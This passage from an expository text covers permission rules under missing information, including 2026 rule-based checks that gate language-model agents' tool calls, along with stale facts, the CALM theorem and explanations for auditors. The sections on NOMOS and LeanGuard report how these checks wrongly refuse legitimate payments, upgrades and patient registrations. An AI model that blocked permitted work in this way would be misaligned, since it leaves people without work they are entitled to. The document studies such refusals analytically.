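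This works less well when a program has several answer sets. Suppose the database records only that Mike's grades are either fair or high. In one answer set, his grades are high and he is eligible. In the other, they are fair, so his eligibility is undetermined and the committee should interview him. Cautious reasoning derives neither conclusion, although the interview rule was meant for exactly this kind of case.

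Gelfond's solution is an operator K, for "known", whose value depends on all the answer sets together. The new rule calls for an interview if neither the student's eligibility nor ineligibility is known. Mike then gets an interview in both answer sets. A hospital that refers undetermined prescriptions to a pharmacist would also need such a rule. Otherwise a prescription could be permitted in one answer set and referred in another, and never reach the pharmacist.

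### Missing facts in permission checks from 2026

Language-model agents can book flights, issue refunds and change records by calling software tools. Several research groups have put a rule-based check between the agent and its tools, and each had to decide what the check does when a fact is missing.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write their rules in Datalog, a restricted logic-programming language, under the closed-world assumption. If the rules derive a denial, the system blocks the action, even if they also derive an approval. If they derive neither, the system applies a default that whoever deploys it has chosen. One of the rules denies a protected call that nobody has approved:

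```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The effect of missing information can differ even between two conditions of the same rule. If the approval is missing from the fact base, the system blocks the call. But if the fact that the call is protected is missing, the rule does not apply, and a system that allows actions by default will allow the call.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, divide rules into two types. A prohibition blocks a call while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until its condition holds. When the relevant fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call pass and a precondition blocks it. They therefore designed their software, which uses a language model to extract rules from written policies, to favour preconditions where a policy requires confirmation or authorisation.

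A prohibition can also depend on the absence of a fact, though, so the type of rule is not a complete guide. One of their banking rules prohibits payments to any recipient whom the user has not named and who does not appear in the transaction history. In 48 runs of ordinary banking tasks, the check refused three payments, two of which were legitimate payments of a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

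Preconditions can also make it impossible to obtain the fact they require. The language model read a policy that told agents to authenticate customers first, and extracted a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. Yu and colleagues automatically remove such tools from the rule, but they do not detect when two rules each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

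To look for wrongful refusals, Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over recorded customer-service tasks that an unchecked agent had completed successfully. The rules would have refused 109 calls, and a second language model judged that the written policies permitted 57 of them. In 48 of those 57, the disagreement was about whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes. Of the other nine refusals, the transcripts supported six and three were wrong. Yu and colleagues also found a fourth wrongful refusal that the judge had missed. All four blocked a cabin upgrade under a ban on modifying basic-economy flights, although the airline's policy allowed the upgrade. The rule was too broad, and no additional fact about the customer would have helped.

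Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, address missing facts inside the conditions themselves. When the data needed to evaluate a condition is missing or malformed, the result is an error, which their system keeps separate from "false". Otherwise a missing allergy record would make "not allergic" true and could authorise the dose. In LeanGuard, the system allows a call only if all of the following hold:

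- at least one rule that permits the call is satisfied;
- every requirement that applies to the call is satisfied;
- no prohibition applies;
- no relevant condition produced an error.

LeanGuard can be stricter than strong negation. The rewritten medication program permits the drug for a desensitised patient whose allergy record is blank, because desensitisation is enough. A LeanGuard policy that also had to read the allergy record would block the dose, because the blank record would cause an error.

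LeanGuard still treats some facts as false when they are not recorded. For example, one of its rules allows an agent to modify a shop order only once, and an order counts as unmodified if the system's log contains no earlier modification. This is a good candidate for closure because every call must pass through the system, which logs it before the tool runs.

Sankar and colleagues tested the system with five language models on simulated customer-service tasks. Without the system, the agents completed 72.7% of the tasks. With it, they completed 68.9% when refusals gave no reason and 70.9% when refusals included the failed rule and a hint. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant. Of the 1,702 calls the system stopped, 164 broke only rules that were stricter than the written policy, and another 72 failed because of faults in the software that connected the check to its data.

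Success on ordinary, legitimate tasks fell much further in a second set, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In these tasks the agents had authority to read records but not to change them. Sankar and colleagues examined 1,918 cases that agents had solved without the check and failed with it. In half of them, all medical, the system had refused to register the patient, and most later calls then failed because the patient did not exist in the records. Most of the others needed a change that nobody had authorised. The check for errors was the first obstacle in only 103 cases. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much distinguishing errors from false conditions reduces success, but they show how much ordinary work stops when permission requires an authorisation that nobody has supplied.

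### When refusing breaches a duty

The case for refusing in doubt assumes that a refusal is safe. Suppose a patient has sepsis, which can kill within hours, and a doctor has prescribed an antibiotic, but the allergy record is blank. The program with strong negation does not permit the drug, so the robot withholds it, and the patient may die of an infection that the drug would have cured.

Whether the program registers a breach depends on how the hospital writes the duty to treat. It might include the same safeguard as the permission:

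```
obliged(give) :- prescribed, urgent, -forbidden(give).
```

If the allergy record is blank, the program derives no duty to treat, so its output shows no breach no matter how long the patient waits. If the hospital drops the last condition, the program derives a duty to give the drug but no permission to give it. This conflicts with the principle of standard deontic logic that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

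One could respond by holding refusals to the same standard as actions, so that the robot may withhold a prescribed drug only if the record shows that the need is not urgent:

```
permitted(withhold) :- -urgent.
```

If the record contains neither "-allergic" nor "-urgent", the robot now has no permission to give the drug and none to withhold it, even though it has to do one or the other. A designer can require proof before an action or before its omission, but requiring proof for both will sometimes leave the robot with no permitted option. The robot then needs a default, and to choose it the designer has to decide which mistake is worse.

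That depends on the drug and the patient. If an allergic reaction would be 50 times as harmful as going without the drug, then giving it does less harm on average when fewer than one in 50 patients with blank records are allergic. For a mild painkiller the ratio might be far higher, and for an antibiotic in sepsis far lower. A hospital could keep the strict rule for routine prescriptions and add a default for urgent ones:

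```
permitted(give) :- prescribed, urgent, not forbidden(give).
```

This permission can be withdrawn when someone records an allergy. Accepting that is reasonable, since the alternative is to leave urgent patients untreated until their records are complete.

### The qualification problem

The strict rule also works only if its author can list every exception. John McCarthy argued that this is hopeless even for simple actions, and called the difficulty the qualification problem. Crossing a river in a rowboat, for example, requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. The author could add conditions until the rule was almost impossible to apply, and people would still think of others.

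A realistic version of the medication rule would face the same difficulty. Besides allergies, it would have to rule out interactions with other drugs, kidney disease, an earlier dose that day, a recall of the batch and much else. Each exception requires another negative entry. If there are 20 exceptions and staff have ruled out each one for 95% of eligible patients, independently of the rest, only about 36% of those patients have a complete record. The program withholds the drug from the other 64%, and it can still permit the drug for a patient whose problem is not on the list.

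Default rules instead rely on the assumption that things are normal, which Brewka and colleagues defend as the best one can do with incomplete information. The original medication program works this way, and the hospital can add exceptions as it discovers them.

Under the strict approach, a newly discovered exception becomes another condition of the permission. Suppose the hospital learns that the drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease and adds "-kidney_disease" to the rule. Every patient whose record lacks that entry immediately loses the permission, even if their kidneys are healthy. The guarantee that no added fact withdraws a permission therefore doesn't cover changes to the rules, which a strict rule is likely to need if its list of exceptions is incomplete.

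The hospital could replace the list with a single fact, "cleared", which a pharmacist enters after reviewing the case. This keeps the rule short and free of "not". But the pharmacist cannot rule out every conceivable exception either, and will clear a patient when nothing seems unusual, so the default assumption has only moved from the program to the pharmacist's judgement.

### Is there a complete list of moral exceptions?

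Even given McCarthy's problem, a complete list might exist and merely be too long to write. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy raises a deeper doubt about morality. His view, particularism, is that moral judgement does not depend on general moral principles. He supports it with holism about reasons, which holds that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the action.

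In one of Dancy's examples, you borrow a book from a friend and then discover that the friend stole it from a library. Normally, borrowing a book from someone is a reason to return it to them. Dancy holds that here it is no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one to take the book to the library.

Dancy also distinguishes what favours an action from what enables something to favour it. If I have promised to do something, the promise favours doing it. That nobody forced me to promise isn't a further reason to do it, but the promise would not be a reason otherwise. Strict rules blur this distinction because they list "promised" and "-forced" side by side as conditions to prove. A default rule comes closer to preserving it, because "promised" is the ground for the conclusion and "not forced" is a condition whose failure stops that ground from supporting it.

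If holism is true of every reason, it is a serious problem for permissions that no fact can withdraw. A monotonic program that permits an action on the basis of certain facts also permits it in every consistent case that includes those facts, whatever else is true. But on the holist view, a further fact might deprive any of those facts of its usual force, so the permission would be safe only if they already included everything that could matter. Dancy does allow that some reasons may never vary, such as the reason against causing unwilling people gratuitous pain. This leaves room for some absolute prohibitions, but it gives little support to permissions that hold in every case.

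Holism does not by itself show that morality lacks general rules, however. John Horty makes this point in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), where he treats a reason as the premise of a default rule that applies in the case at hand. A default can lose to a stronger one, or another consideration can exclude it so that its premise is no reason at all. The borrowed book is a case of exclusion. In the notation used here, it looks like this:

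```
reason(return_to_friend)  :- borrowed, not excluded(d1).
excluded(d1)              :- stolen.
reason(return_to_library) :- stolen.
```

Here "d1" names the default about borrowing. Adding "stolen" removes the reason to return the book to the friend and creates a reason to return it to the library. Borrowing is therefore a reason in one case and not in the other, even though the same three general rules apply to any borrowed book. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend the same point with a simpler principle, under which the pleasure an action produces counts in its favour unless the pleasure is sadistic.

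Dancy accepts that such a system is possible but thinks it would be a kind of cosmic accident if a finite set of rules captured how reasons behave. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply by pointing to how people learn moral concepts. We learn to call actions right or wrong from a limited number of examples and then apply the words to new cases. Our ability to do this would be hard to explain if right actions had nothing in common that we could detect. A particularist can answer that people may recognise a pattern, as they recognise a face, without being able to state it as rules.

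That answer may be correct about people, but it gives a programmer nothing to encode. The programmer can follow Horty and use general rules with exclusions, adding more exclusions as cases reveal them. Such rules accommodate holism only because a further fact can exclude a reason, so permissions based on them can still be withdrawn.

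## What happens when an agent acts on old or late facts?

A program can withdraw a permission at any time, but a robot cannot take back a tablet that a patient has swallowed. Suppose the hospital's laboratory keeps its own records and sends copies to the robot. The medication program may then withdraw its permission too late:

| Time | Event | Verdict from the robot's facts | Verdict from all recorded facts |
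|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The robot runs the program | permitted | permitted |
| 9:05 | The laboratory records an allergy | permitted | forbidden |
| 9:10 | The robot gives the drug | permitted | forbidden |
| 9:20 | The laboratory's entry reaches the robot | forbidden | forbidden |

The entry was late because it reached the robot 15 minutes after the laboratory had it. Facts can also be old. If a nurse records "-allergic" in March and the patient develops an allergy in May, the nurse's entry is no longer true, even if every machine in the hospital has it. Faster messages would help with late entries but not with old ones.

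### Duties after the dose

When the entry arrives at 9:20, the program derives the prohibition and the duty to call the nurse. With the rules added earlier for broken duties, it also derives "violated(give)" and a duty to monitor the patient, whether or not the robot was at fault. It derives no other duties, because a program contains only the duties that its rules create. If the drug is running through a drip, nothing yet obliges the robot to stop it, to get help for a reaction or to report the dose. The hospital has to add rules for these duties:

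```
obliged(stop)       :- running, forbidden(give).
obliged(get_doctor) :- violated(give), reaction, not doctor_there.
obliged(report)     :- violated(give), not dose_reported.
```

The existing rule about calling the nurse cannot replace the report rule. If the laboratory phoned the nurse about the allergy at 9:06, the entry "nurse_told" blocks the duty to call, even though the nurse does not know that the robot has given the drug. If the doctor cancels the prescription at 9:25, the cancellation deletes "prescribed" and ends the duty to call. Duties that follow an action should therefore depend on the record of the action, not on the conditions that once permitted it.

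In the logic of Kalala and colleagues, a changeable statement is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action does not make it false. Applied to the duty to report, this rule suggests that "a report is due" should become true when the dose is given and stay true until the report is made.

Their logic also creates the duty at the moment of the action, whereas the medication program derives the duty to monitor ten minutes after the dose. A hospital can close this gap by attaching a duty to every dose:

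```
obliged(watch) :- given, not watched.
```

The robot then watches every patient for a while, whether or not it knows of an allergy. It spends most of this time on patients who turn out to be fine, but a late allergy entry can't delay the monitoring.

### The CALM theorem

At 9:10 the robot could not tell from its fact base that an entry was missing. A theorem about networks of computers shows that this problem affects every permission that another fact could withdraw.

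*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) introduces the theorem with two tasks, detecting deadlocks in a database and garbage collection. Transactions lock the records they use, and two transactions are deadlocked if each is waiting for a record that the other has locked. If the information about which transactions are waiting for which is spread over several machines, any machine that finds a circle of waits can report a deadlock at once, because no later information will remove the circle. Garbage collection frees the memory of objects that a program can no longer reach. A machine that has found no reference to an object cannot safely delete the object until it has checked with all the other machines, because one of them may hold a reference.

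Waiting for the others in this way is called coordination. According to the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that further input never removes an output. "Consistent" means that the program produces the same outputs whatever order the messages arrive in. Hellerstein presented the theorem as a conjecture in 2010, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues later proved it for database queries. To separate coordination from the ordinary sending of data, they asked whether the machines would still need to exchange messages if one of them already held all the data. A garbage collector's machines would, because the one with all the data could not otherwise determine that the others had nothing to add.

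Permission to give the drug resembles the garbage case, since it requires that no prohibition exists anywhere. Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, makes the comparison exact by extending the theorem to any function f from inputs to outputs, provided one can say when one input or output extends another. The function is monotone if extending the input only ever extends the output. With conclusions as outputs, the medication program gives:

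f({prescribed}) = {permitted(give)}

f({prescribed, allergic}) = {forbidden(give), obliged(call_nurse)}

The added facts remove the permission, so the larger input does not yield a larger output. The theorem implies that robots acting on this permission need to coordinate.

According to Hellerstein, the coordination has to achieve a commitment, which is a decision that irrevocably rules out something that was still possible. In his example, three people vote for one of two candidates, and the first two ballots go to different candidates. The registrar can announce that nobody has a majority yet, because a later announcement of the winner would add to that statement without contradicting it. But the registrar must close the polls before announcing, as a final result, that there is no winner, because the third ballot would contradict that.

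Giving the drug is more like the final result. To keep its machines consistent, the hospital could lock the patient's record so that nobody can enter an allergy until the dose has been given. All the machines would then agree that the dose came before the entry, but an allergic patient could still react to the drug. The theorem is about agreement between machines, so a consistent system can still harm people. The lock could make things worse by keeping a nurse from entering an allergy she has just discovered.

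The 2026 version also covers tasks with several acceptable outputs, which include programs with several answer sets. Coordination is then unnecessary only if every acceptable output still has an acceptable extension when the input grows, and any two acceptable outputs have an acceptable extension in common. Two robots might use these rules to decide which of them gives a dose:

```
gives(robot1) :- not gives(robot2).
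gives(robot2) :- not gives(robot1).
```

The program has two answer sets, and in each one only one of the two robots gives the drug. If each robot runs the program separately and picks the answer set in which it gives the drug itself, the patient gets two doses, even though both robots had all the facts.

A program can use "not" without requiring coordination, because the theorem concerns what the program concludes rather than how it is written. Hellerstein gives the example of two processing stages that each negate a statement. Together they leave it unchanged, so the pair is monotone. The cautious prohibition from the previous section works in the same way. Late entries cannot remove the permission, so the robots need no coordination to rely on it, although the entry "-allergic" can still become outdated.

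#### Knowing where a fact would be

The original theorem assumes that no machine has information about how the facts are distributed. Zinn (2012), in *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness*, drops this assumption and lets each machine compute whether a given fact would be stored on it. A machine can then safely treat a fact as absent if it would store that fact but doesn't have it. This lets the machines compute more than the monotone tasks without coordination. Zinn proves that they can compute exactly those tasks in which adding a fact never removes a conclusion if that fact mentions at least one person or thing that the existing facts do not.

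A hospital can use this by keeping all of a patient's allergy entries on one server and having the robot read it. A missing entry then means that nobody has recorded an allergy, so the robot does not have to ask every department. An entry about a newly admitted patient does not change the permissions for other patients. However, Zinn's result concerns a fixed set of facts, so it does not protect the patient if somebody records an allergy a minute after the robot has looked.

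### What the order of arrival changes

If the robot reruns the medication program on its full fact base, the order in which the facts arrived does not affect the final verdict. Li and Lee (2025), in *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*, prove conditions under which machines that have received the same inputs end up in the same state. Merging two states must be associative, commutative and idempotent, so that the grouping, order and repetition of merges do not matter. Recording an input must also have the same effect as merging in a state that contains only that input. Taking the union of sets of facts meets these conditions, so robots that pool their facts this way and rerun the same stratified program reach the same verdict.

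Two robots that receive the same facts in different orders can still act differently. A robot that receives "allergic" before "prescribed" never has permission to give the drug. A robot that receives "prescribed" first and acts at once gives the drug. Both later derive the same prohibition, but the second also has "given" in its fact base, with the duties that follow from it. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe nonmonotonic programs as sensitive to order, and this applies to programs that release conclusions while facts are still arriving. A program that runs once, after all the facts have arrived, is not sensitive to order, but a robot can rarely wait that long.

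Corrections are harder to handle because a union of sets never deletes anything. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe how Amazon's engineers dealt with this in a shopping cart whose contents were spread over several servers. Added items went into one set and deleted items into another, and both sets only grew. An item was in the cart if it was in the first set but not the second. The servers could combine both sets in any order. Checkout was still a problem, because an order that reached a server before some of the updates would ignore them. In a later design, the customer's device sent a list of all its earlier updates with the order, and each server waited until it had processed everything on the list.

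The doctor's software could attach a similar list to a prescription, showing every entry in the patient's record at the time the doctor signed. The robot would then wait until it had received all of those entries. In the timeline, this would have helped only if the doctor had signed after 9:05.

### How quickly facts go out of date

A simple model shows how much the age of a fact matters. Suppose that the facts that could reverse a verdict change at an average rate of r per hour, and that a change is equally likely at any moment. If one divides t hours into n short intervals, the chance of no change in a given interval is about 1 − rt/n. The chance of no change in any of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rt) as the intervals shrink. The chance that the facts have changed after t hours is therefore

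1 − e^(−rt)

For r = 0.01, or one change every 100 hours on average, this gives:

| Age of the facts | Chance that they are out of date |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% |
| 5 hours | 5% |
| 1 day | 21% |
| 3 days | 51% |
| 1 week | 81% |

If a fact changes at a rate of 0.01 per hour, a robot that copies the records once a day and gives drugs at random times would act on an outdated fact about 11% of the time. If a permission depends on several independent facts, their rates add. With five such facts, each changing at 0.01 per hour, the chance that at least one has changed after an hour is about 5%.

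Only changes that could reverse the verdict should count towards r. For a robot that knows only of a prescription, the test of counting negations identifies two such changes, a new allergy entry and a cancelled prescription. Facts also change at very different rates. For example, patients move between beds far more often than they develop allergies.

The model has limits. It counts a fact as out of date after any change, even if the fact has since changed back. It also assumes that facts change at a constant rate, whereas a newly admitted patient may have a dozen test results in one morning and none for the rest of the week. It does not cover an allergy that the patient had all along but nobody recorded, because that risk does not grow with the age of the record.

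### Rechecking just before acting

A verdict can become outdated between the time an agent checks the facts and the time it acts on them. Programmers call this interval the gap between time of check and time of use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes it in agents that use a language model to operate software tools. Such an agent may read a calendar and later book a meeting, assuming the calendar has not changed.

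Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. An agent looks at the page, takes perhaps ten seconds to plan and then clicks. Meanwhile, an advertisement may load over the button, a price may change or a one-time code may expire. All ten agents acted on an outdated page in at least one of these situations. Jiang and colleagues then added software to one agent that monitors the page during planning and cancels the action if the page has changed. This cut the time between the last check of the page and the action from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds, and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. The agent, which had failed all 14 test cases, now passed them all in ten runs each. Warning the agent in its instructions that pages can change made no difference. However, harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also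 make the software cancel an action.

How useful a recheck is depends on how old the facts are and how fast they change. If an allergy record changes at a rate of 0.01 per hour, the chance of a change within ten seconds is about 3 in 100,000, so rechecking a ten-second-old copy would achieve little. Replacing a day-old copy would reduce the risk of acting on an outdated record from 21% to almost nothing.

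The recheck also has to reach the right source. At 9:10 the robot's own copy still showed no allergy, so only a query to the laboratory would have prevented the dose. Krishnan, Niu and colleagues (2008) define two standards for such checks in *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing*. Under the weak standard, a system may grant a request if it can verify that the request was authorised at some recent time. Under the strong standard, that time must fall between the request and the action. Each standard has a stricter version that limits the time between the confirmation and the action. If a nurse asks for the dose at 9:08, a confirmation from 9:00 could satisfy the weak standard, but the strong one would require the robot to ask again, and it would then find the allergy.

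Krishnan and colleagues set aside delays that occur before a fact enters the authoritative record, as when a company has dismissed an employee but nobody has updated the database. Rechecking the record cannot reveal an allergy that a nurse has noticed but not yet entered.

A recheck is also impossible if the network is down. The CAP theorem, which Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved for a simple shared register, states that when a network failure splits a system in two, the system cannot guarantee both consistency and an answer to every request. Hellerstein shows that the tasks that can have both are exactly those that meet his monotonicity condition. The permission in the medication program does not meet this condition, so the robot must either wait for the connection, with the risks of refusing by default, or act on its own copy of the facts.

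Even after a successful recheck, the facts can change in the short time before the agent acts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a condition and carry it out only if the condition still holds. Similarly, a hospital could use a drug cabinet that opens only if the allergy record has not changed since the robot checked it.

### Letting facts expire

Checking before every action can be slow, and some agents are often offline. A system can instead give each fact or permission a limited lifetime. The 2011 paper *Context-aware Authorization in Highly Dynamic Environments* describes one such scheme, called leasing, in which a system grants access once and then renews it periodically.

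In the model above, the risk that facts are out of date reaches p after −ln(1 − p)/r hours. If r is 0.01 per hour, a hospital that accepts a 5% risk would let facts expire after about five hours. A shorter limit would require more renewals, and more patients would wait because a renewal had failed. A five-hour limit would not have prevented the dose in the timeline, because the robot's facts were only ten minutes old.

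Letting a fact expire is dangerous when the fact supports a prohibition. If "allergic" expires and the program deletes it, the prohibition disappears and the permission returns, even though nobody has found that the patient can tolerate the drug. "Prescribed" and "desensitised" can safely expire because deleting them can never create the permission, but "allergic" should stay in the fact base until somebody withdraws it.

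*Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) draws a related distinction between expired and revoked authorisations in web applications. An authorisation expires when the software has no sufficiently recent evidence for it, and new evidence can restore it. An authorisation is revoked when there is strong evidence that it should no longer apply, and only an explicit new authorisation can restore it. Lifetimes can also vary with the evidence, so that creating an object counts for longer than using it once.

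The hospital can put the time limit on the check instead of the allergy:

```
permitted(give) :- prescribed, recent_check, not forbidden(give).
```

"Recent_check" holds if somebody has checked for allergies within the past five hours. When it expires, the robot loses its permission to give the drug, and a known allergy still forbids it.

### Examining the patient first

An agent can also look at the world instead of the record. Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues, in *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus*, build this into ethical reasoning with a relation K(s′, s), which means that the agent in situation s considers s′ possible. The agent knows whatever is true in all the situations it considers possible, and a sensing action eliminates the situations that do not match what it perceives. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*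 (2024) explains that a sensing action changes only what the agent knows, and that the standard version of the logic requires every action to change either the world or the agent's knowledge, but not both.

In the example that Pagnucco and colleagues use, a self-driving car cannot stop in time for a pedestrian. It can go straight and kill this person, or swerve into a side road where, unknown to the car, two others are crossing. If it first senses what is on the left, it can take them into account. In the hospital, the robot could ask the patient about allergies or request a test:

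```
obliged(test) :- prescribed, not allergic, not -allergic,
                 not desensitised.
```

The last condition spares desensitised patients the test, since the robot may give them the drug whatever the result. Unlike a recheck of the records, a test can reveal an unrecorded allergy. But it takes time, and the result starts to age as soon as the robot has it. Some tests also break the rule that sensing leaves the world unchanged. A skin test, for example, exposes the patient to a small amount of the drug.

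### Choosing actions that can be stopped

If the robot cannot wait for better information, it may be able to choose an action it can interrupt. Suppose it starts a one-hour drip at 9:10. When the allergy entry arrives at 9:20, the patient has received a sixth of the dose, and the robot can stop the rest. Stopping early greatly reduces any harm that grows with the dose, but it may not help much with a severe allergy, because a small amount can set off a reaction. The drip also occupies equipment and staff for an hour. Agents that handle money can often reserve a payment and complete it later, which uses fewer resources.

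### Recomputing only what has changed

Receiving the allergy entry promptly doesn't help if the robot still acts on the verdict from 9:00. The simplest solution is to rerun the whole program after every new fact. This takes almost no time with three rules but may take too long with many rules and patients.

A truth maintenance system links each conclusion to the facts, present or absent, that support it. When "allergic" arrives, the system follows these links to the prohibition, the permission and the duty to call, and leaves other conclusions unchanged. Similarly, in multi-shot solving, an answer set solver keeps running between queries, accepts new facts and rules, and reuses its earlier work. Both methods take more memory and are harder to program than a fresh run. They also depend on complete links, so neither can withdraw a prohibition that a clerk has copied into the fact base.

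Agents based on language models often store what they learn as text, with no rules to link one statement to another. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents notice when a new remark makes an old one obsolete. In one example, a user says he cycles to work, mentions months later that he has broken his leg, and then asks for a commuting plan. Across 400 such scenarios with three questions each, the best system answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The systems often retrieved the newer remark but did not act on it. Models released since the test may do better.

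*PACMI* (2026) adds dependency links to an agent's memory, so that a new remark can invalidate older entries that depend on an outdated one. In tests, this made the status of stored entries more accurate, but the agent's final answers showed no statistically significant improvement. The medication program has an advantage because its rules already link "allergic" to the permission. But if a nurse writes "came out in hives last time", a person or another system still has to turn that into the fact "allergic" before the program can withdraw the permission.

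## How can a reversed verdict be explained to an auditor?

An auditor who reviews the dose from the previous section finds that the program permitted it at 9:00 and forbade it at 9:20. She may ask why the program permitted the dose, why it did not forbid it instead, and why the verdict changed. An answer to one of these questions often doesn't answer the others. For example, the prescription helps explain why the program permitted the dose, but it doesn't explain why the verdict changed, because the prescription was still there when the permission disappeared.

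Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, similarly sort explanations by the question they answer. Attributive explanations answer why a system reached an outcome, contrastive ones why it did not reach another, and actionable ones how somebody could change the system to get a better outcome. Few methods provide actionable explanations. None of the three classes is specifically about a change that has already happened. Čyras and colleagues also argue that symbolic rules alone don't make a system explainable. An auditor needs help with thousands of rules, even if she can read a few on her own.

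### Why this verdict?

Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib (2008), in *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics*, explain a single conclusion with a graph. Each point in the graph is a statement marked true or false, with arrows leading to the reasons for its mark. For a true statement, the reasons are the conditions of one rule that derives it. For a false statement, they are a minimal set of failed conditions that blocks every rule for it. The arrows end at one of three labels, which stand for a fact, a statement that no rule or fact supports, and an assumption.

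Written as an indented list, the graph for the permission at 9:00 is:

```
permitted(give): true
    prescribed: true          (fact)
    forbidden(give): false
        allergic: false       (no rule or fact)
```

Once the allergy entry arrives, the graph for the same statement becomes:

```
permitted(give): false
    forbidden(give): true
        allergic: true        (fact)
        desensitised: false   (no rule or fact)
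```

The label for assumptions matters when a program has several answer sets. In one answer set of the program that lets either of two robots give a dose, robot 1 gives it because robot 2 does not, and the graph marks "robot 2 does not" as an assumption. The auditor can see from this label that the rules left a choice open. Graphs for the medication program never need the label, because the well-founded semantics already makes every statement in that program either true or false, so none can require an assumption.

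A statement can have more than one graph. If the fact base contains "prescribed" and "desensitised", the prohibition fails for two reasons, the missing allergy and the desensitisation, either of which is enough to block the rule. An auditor who sees only the graph with the missing allergy might wrongly expect that adding an allergy entry would withdraw the permission.

These graphs explain a finished answer set, so they can't help when the program has none. Pontelli and colleagues therefore add a second kind of graph, which a programmer can request while the solver is still running to find out why it is making a statement both true and false. This could help a hospital whose records contain both "allergic" and "-allergic".

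Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, get their explanations from the way the program runs. Their system, s(CASP), starts from a question such as "permitted(give)?" and works backwards through the rules. The proof it finds is a tree, and the tree is the explanation. To prove negated conditions, s(CASP) first writes a set of dual rules, which specify when a statement fails. It forms Clark's completion of the program and negates both sides. For the prohibition, this gives:

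```
not forbidden(give) :- not allergic.
not forbidden(give) :- allergic, desensitised.
```

The condition "allergic" in the lower rule is logically unnecessary, but s(CASP) includes such conditions so that two dual rules do not cover the same case and produce duplicate explanations. The condition also keeps the allergy in the tree when a desensitisation has restored a permission, so the auditor can see that an exception was involved.

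The trees s(CASP) produces contain only what is needed to answer the question, plus a check that the program's constraints hold. In one example, Bob goes to the opera or stays at home each day, and he always stays at home on Mondays. When asked when Bob goes to the opera, s(CASP) returns one answer, any day except Monday. The standard solver clingo returns 64 answer sets for the same week, one for each way of filling the other six days. xclingo, an explanation tool built on clingo, took ten times as long as s(CASP) because it had to process all 64.

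In another example, the program recommends an implanted lens for Peter, a short-sighted patient. The tree also shows why the program rejected the other treatments: glasses because Peter plays sports, contact lenses because he is afraid to touch his eyes, and laser surgery because he is short of money. A doctor can check each reason. The claim about money depends on a rule that students are short of money unless their parents are rich, and on the lack of any entry about Peter's parents. The tree lets the doctor see that this entry is missing, possibly because nobody asked.

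xclingo explains verdicts with causal graphs, which, as Arias and colleagues point out, treat negated conditions as assumptions and do not justify them. Its explanation of the 9:00 permission would include the prescription but not the reason there was no prohibition. LABAS, by contrast, justifies every negated condition, which can produce too much detail to read. An auditor of a program with exceptions needs to see at least the negated conditions on which the verdict depends.

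s(CASP) can also turn its trees into English, using either a general translation or patterns that the programmer supplies. As with the unseen train at the railroad crossing, the accurate pattern for "not allergic" is "there is no record of an allergy", not "the patient is not allergic".

### Why not the other verdict?

People who ask "Why P?" often mean "Why P rather than Q?" The computer scientist Tim Miller drew AI researchers' attention to this in a 2019 survey of social science research on explanation. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that a good answer gives a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q.

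*Explainable Answer-set Programming* (Geibinger, 2023) treats this as a search for a fact base F′ that differs as little as possible from the original fact base F but, under the same rules, does not produce the original answer set. In the paper's example, a program classifies a bug with six legs, two eyes and two wings as a beetle. If the bug had five eyes, the program would classify it as a fly, so the answer to "Why a beetle rather than something else?" is that the bug has two eyes. This method resembles the search for a smallest reversal described earlier, but it may also delete facts.

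Suppose the medication program has the facts "prescribed" and "allergic", and the auditor asks why it forbids the drug rather than permitting it. Either deleting "allergic" or adding "desensitised" would make the program permit the drug. Each changes one fact, so we can't choose between them by counting changes. Geibinger notes that the right measure of difference depends on the problem. An auditor who suspects a wrong entry needs to know about the allergy, while a doctor planning treatment may care more about desensitisation. The search must also look for a change that reverses the verdict, not just one that alters the answer set, because adding "nurse_told" changes the answer set but leaves the drug forbidden.

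In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) compute causes for P and Q and compare them. They define the problem for propositional logic and solve it with answer set programming.

In formal argumentation, a program draws its conclusions from arguments that attack and defend one another. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) presents a method for explaining why such a program accepts one argument, the fact, but not another, the foil. The method lists the arguments that defend the fact, lists the arguments whose attacks on the foil go unanswered, and returns the arguments that appear on both lists.

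One example adapts a system that the Dutch police use to find fraudulent web shops, since the real one cannot be published. A complaint normally leads to an investigation, and if the investigation finds a suspicious web address, the program concludes that the shop is fraudulent. Withdrawing the complaint blocks the investigation, and registration with the chamber of commerce blocks the conclusion, though each of these exceptions has its own exception. If the program accepts that the complaint was withdrawn and that the shop is registered, both facts count against the conclusion of fraud, but only the withdrawal also explains why the investigation rule does not apply. The withdrawal alone therefore answers the question of why the program both set that rule aside and did not find fraud.

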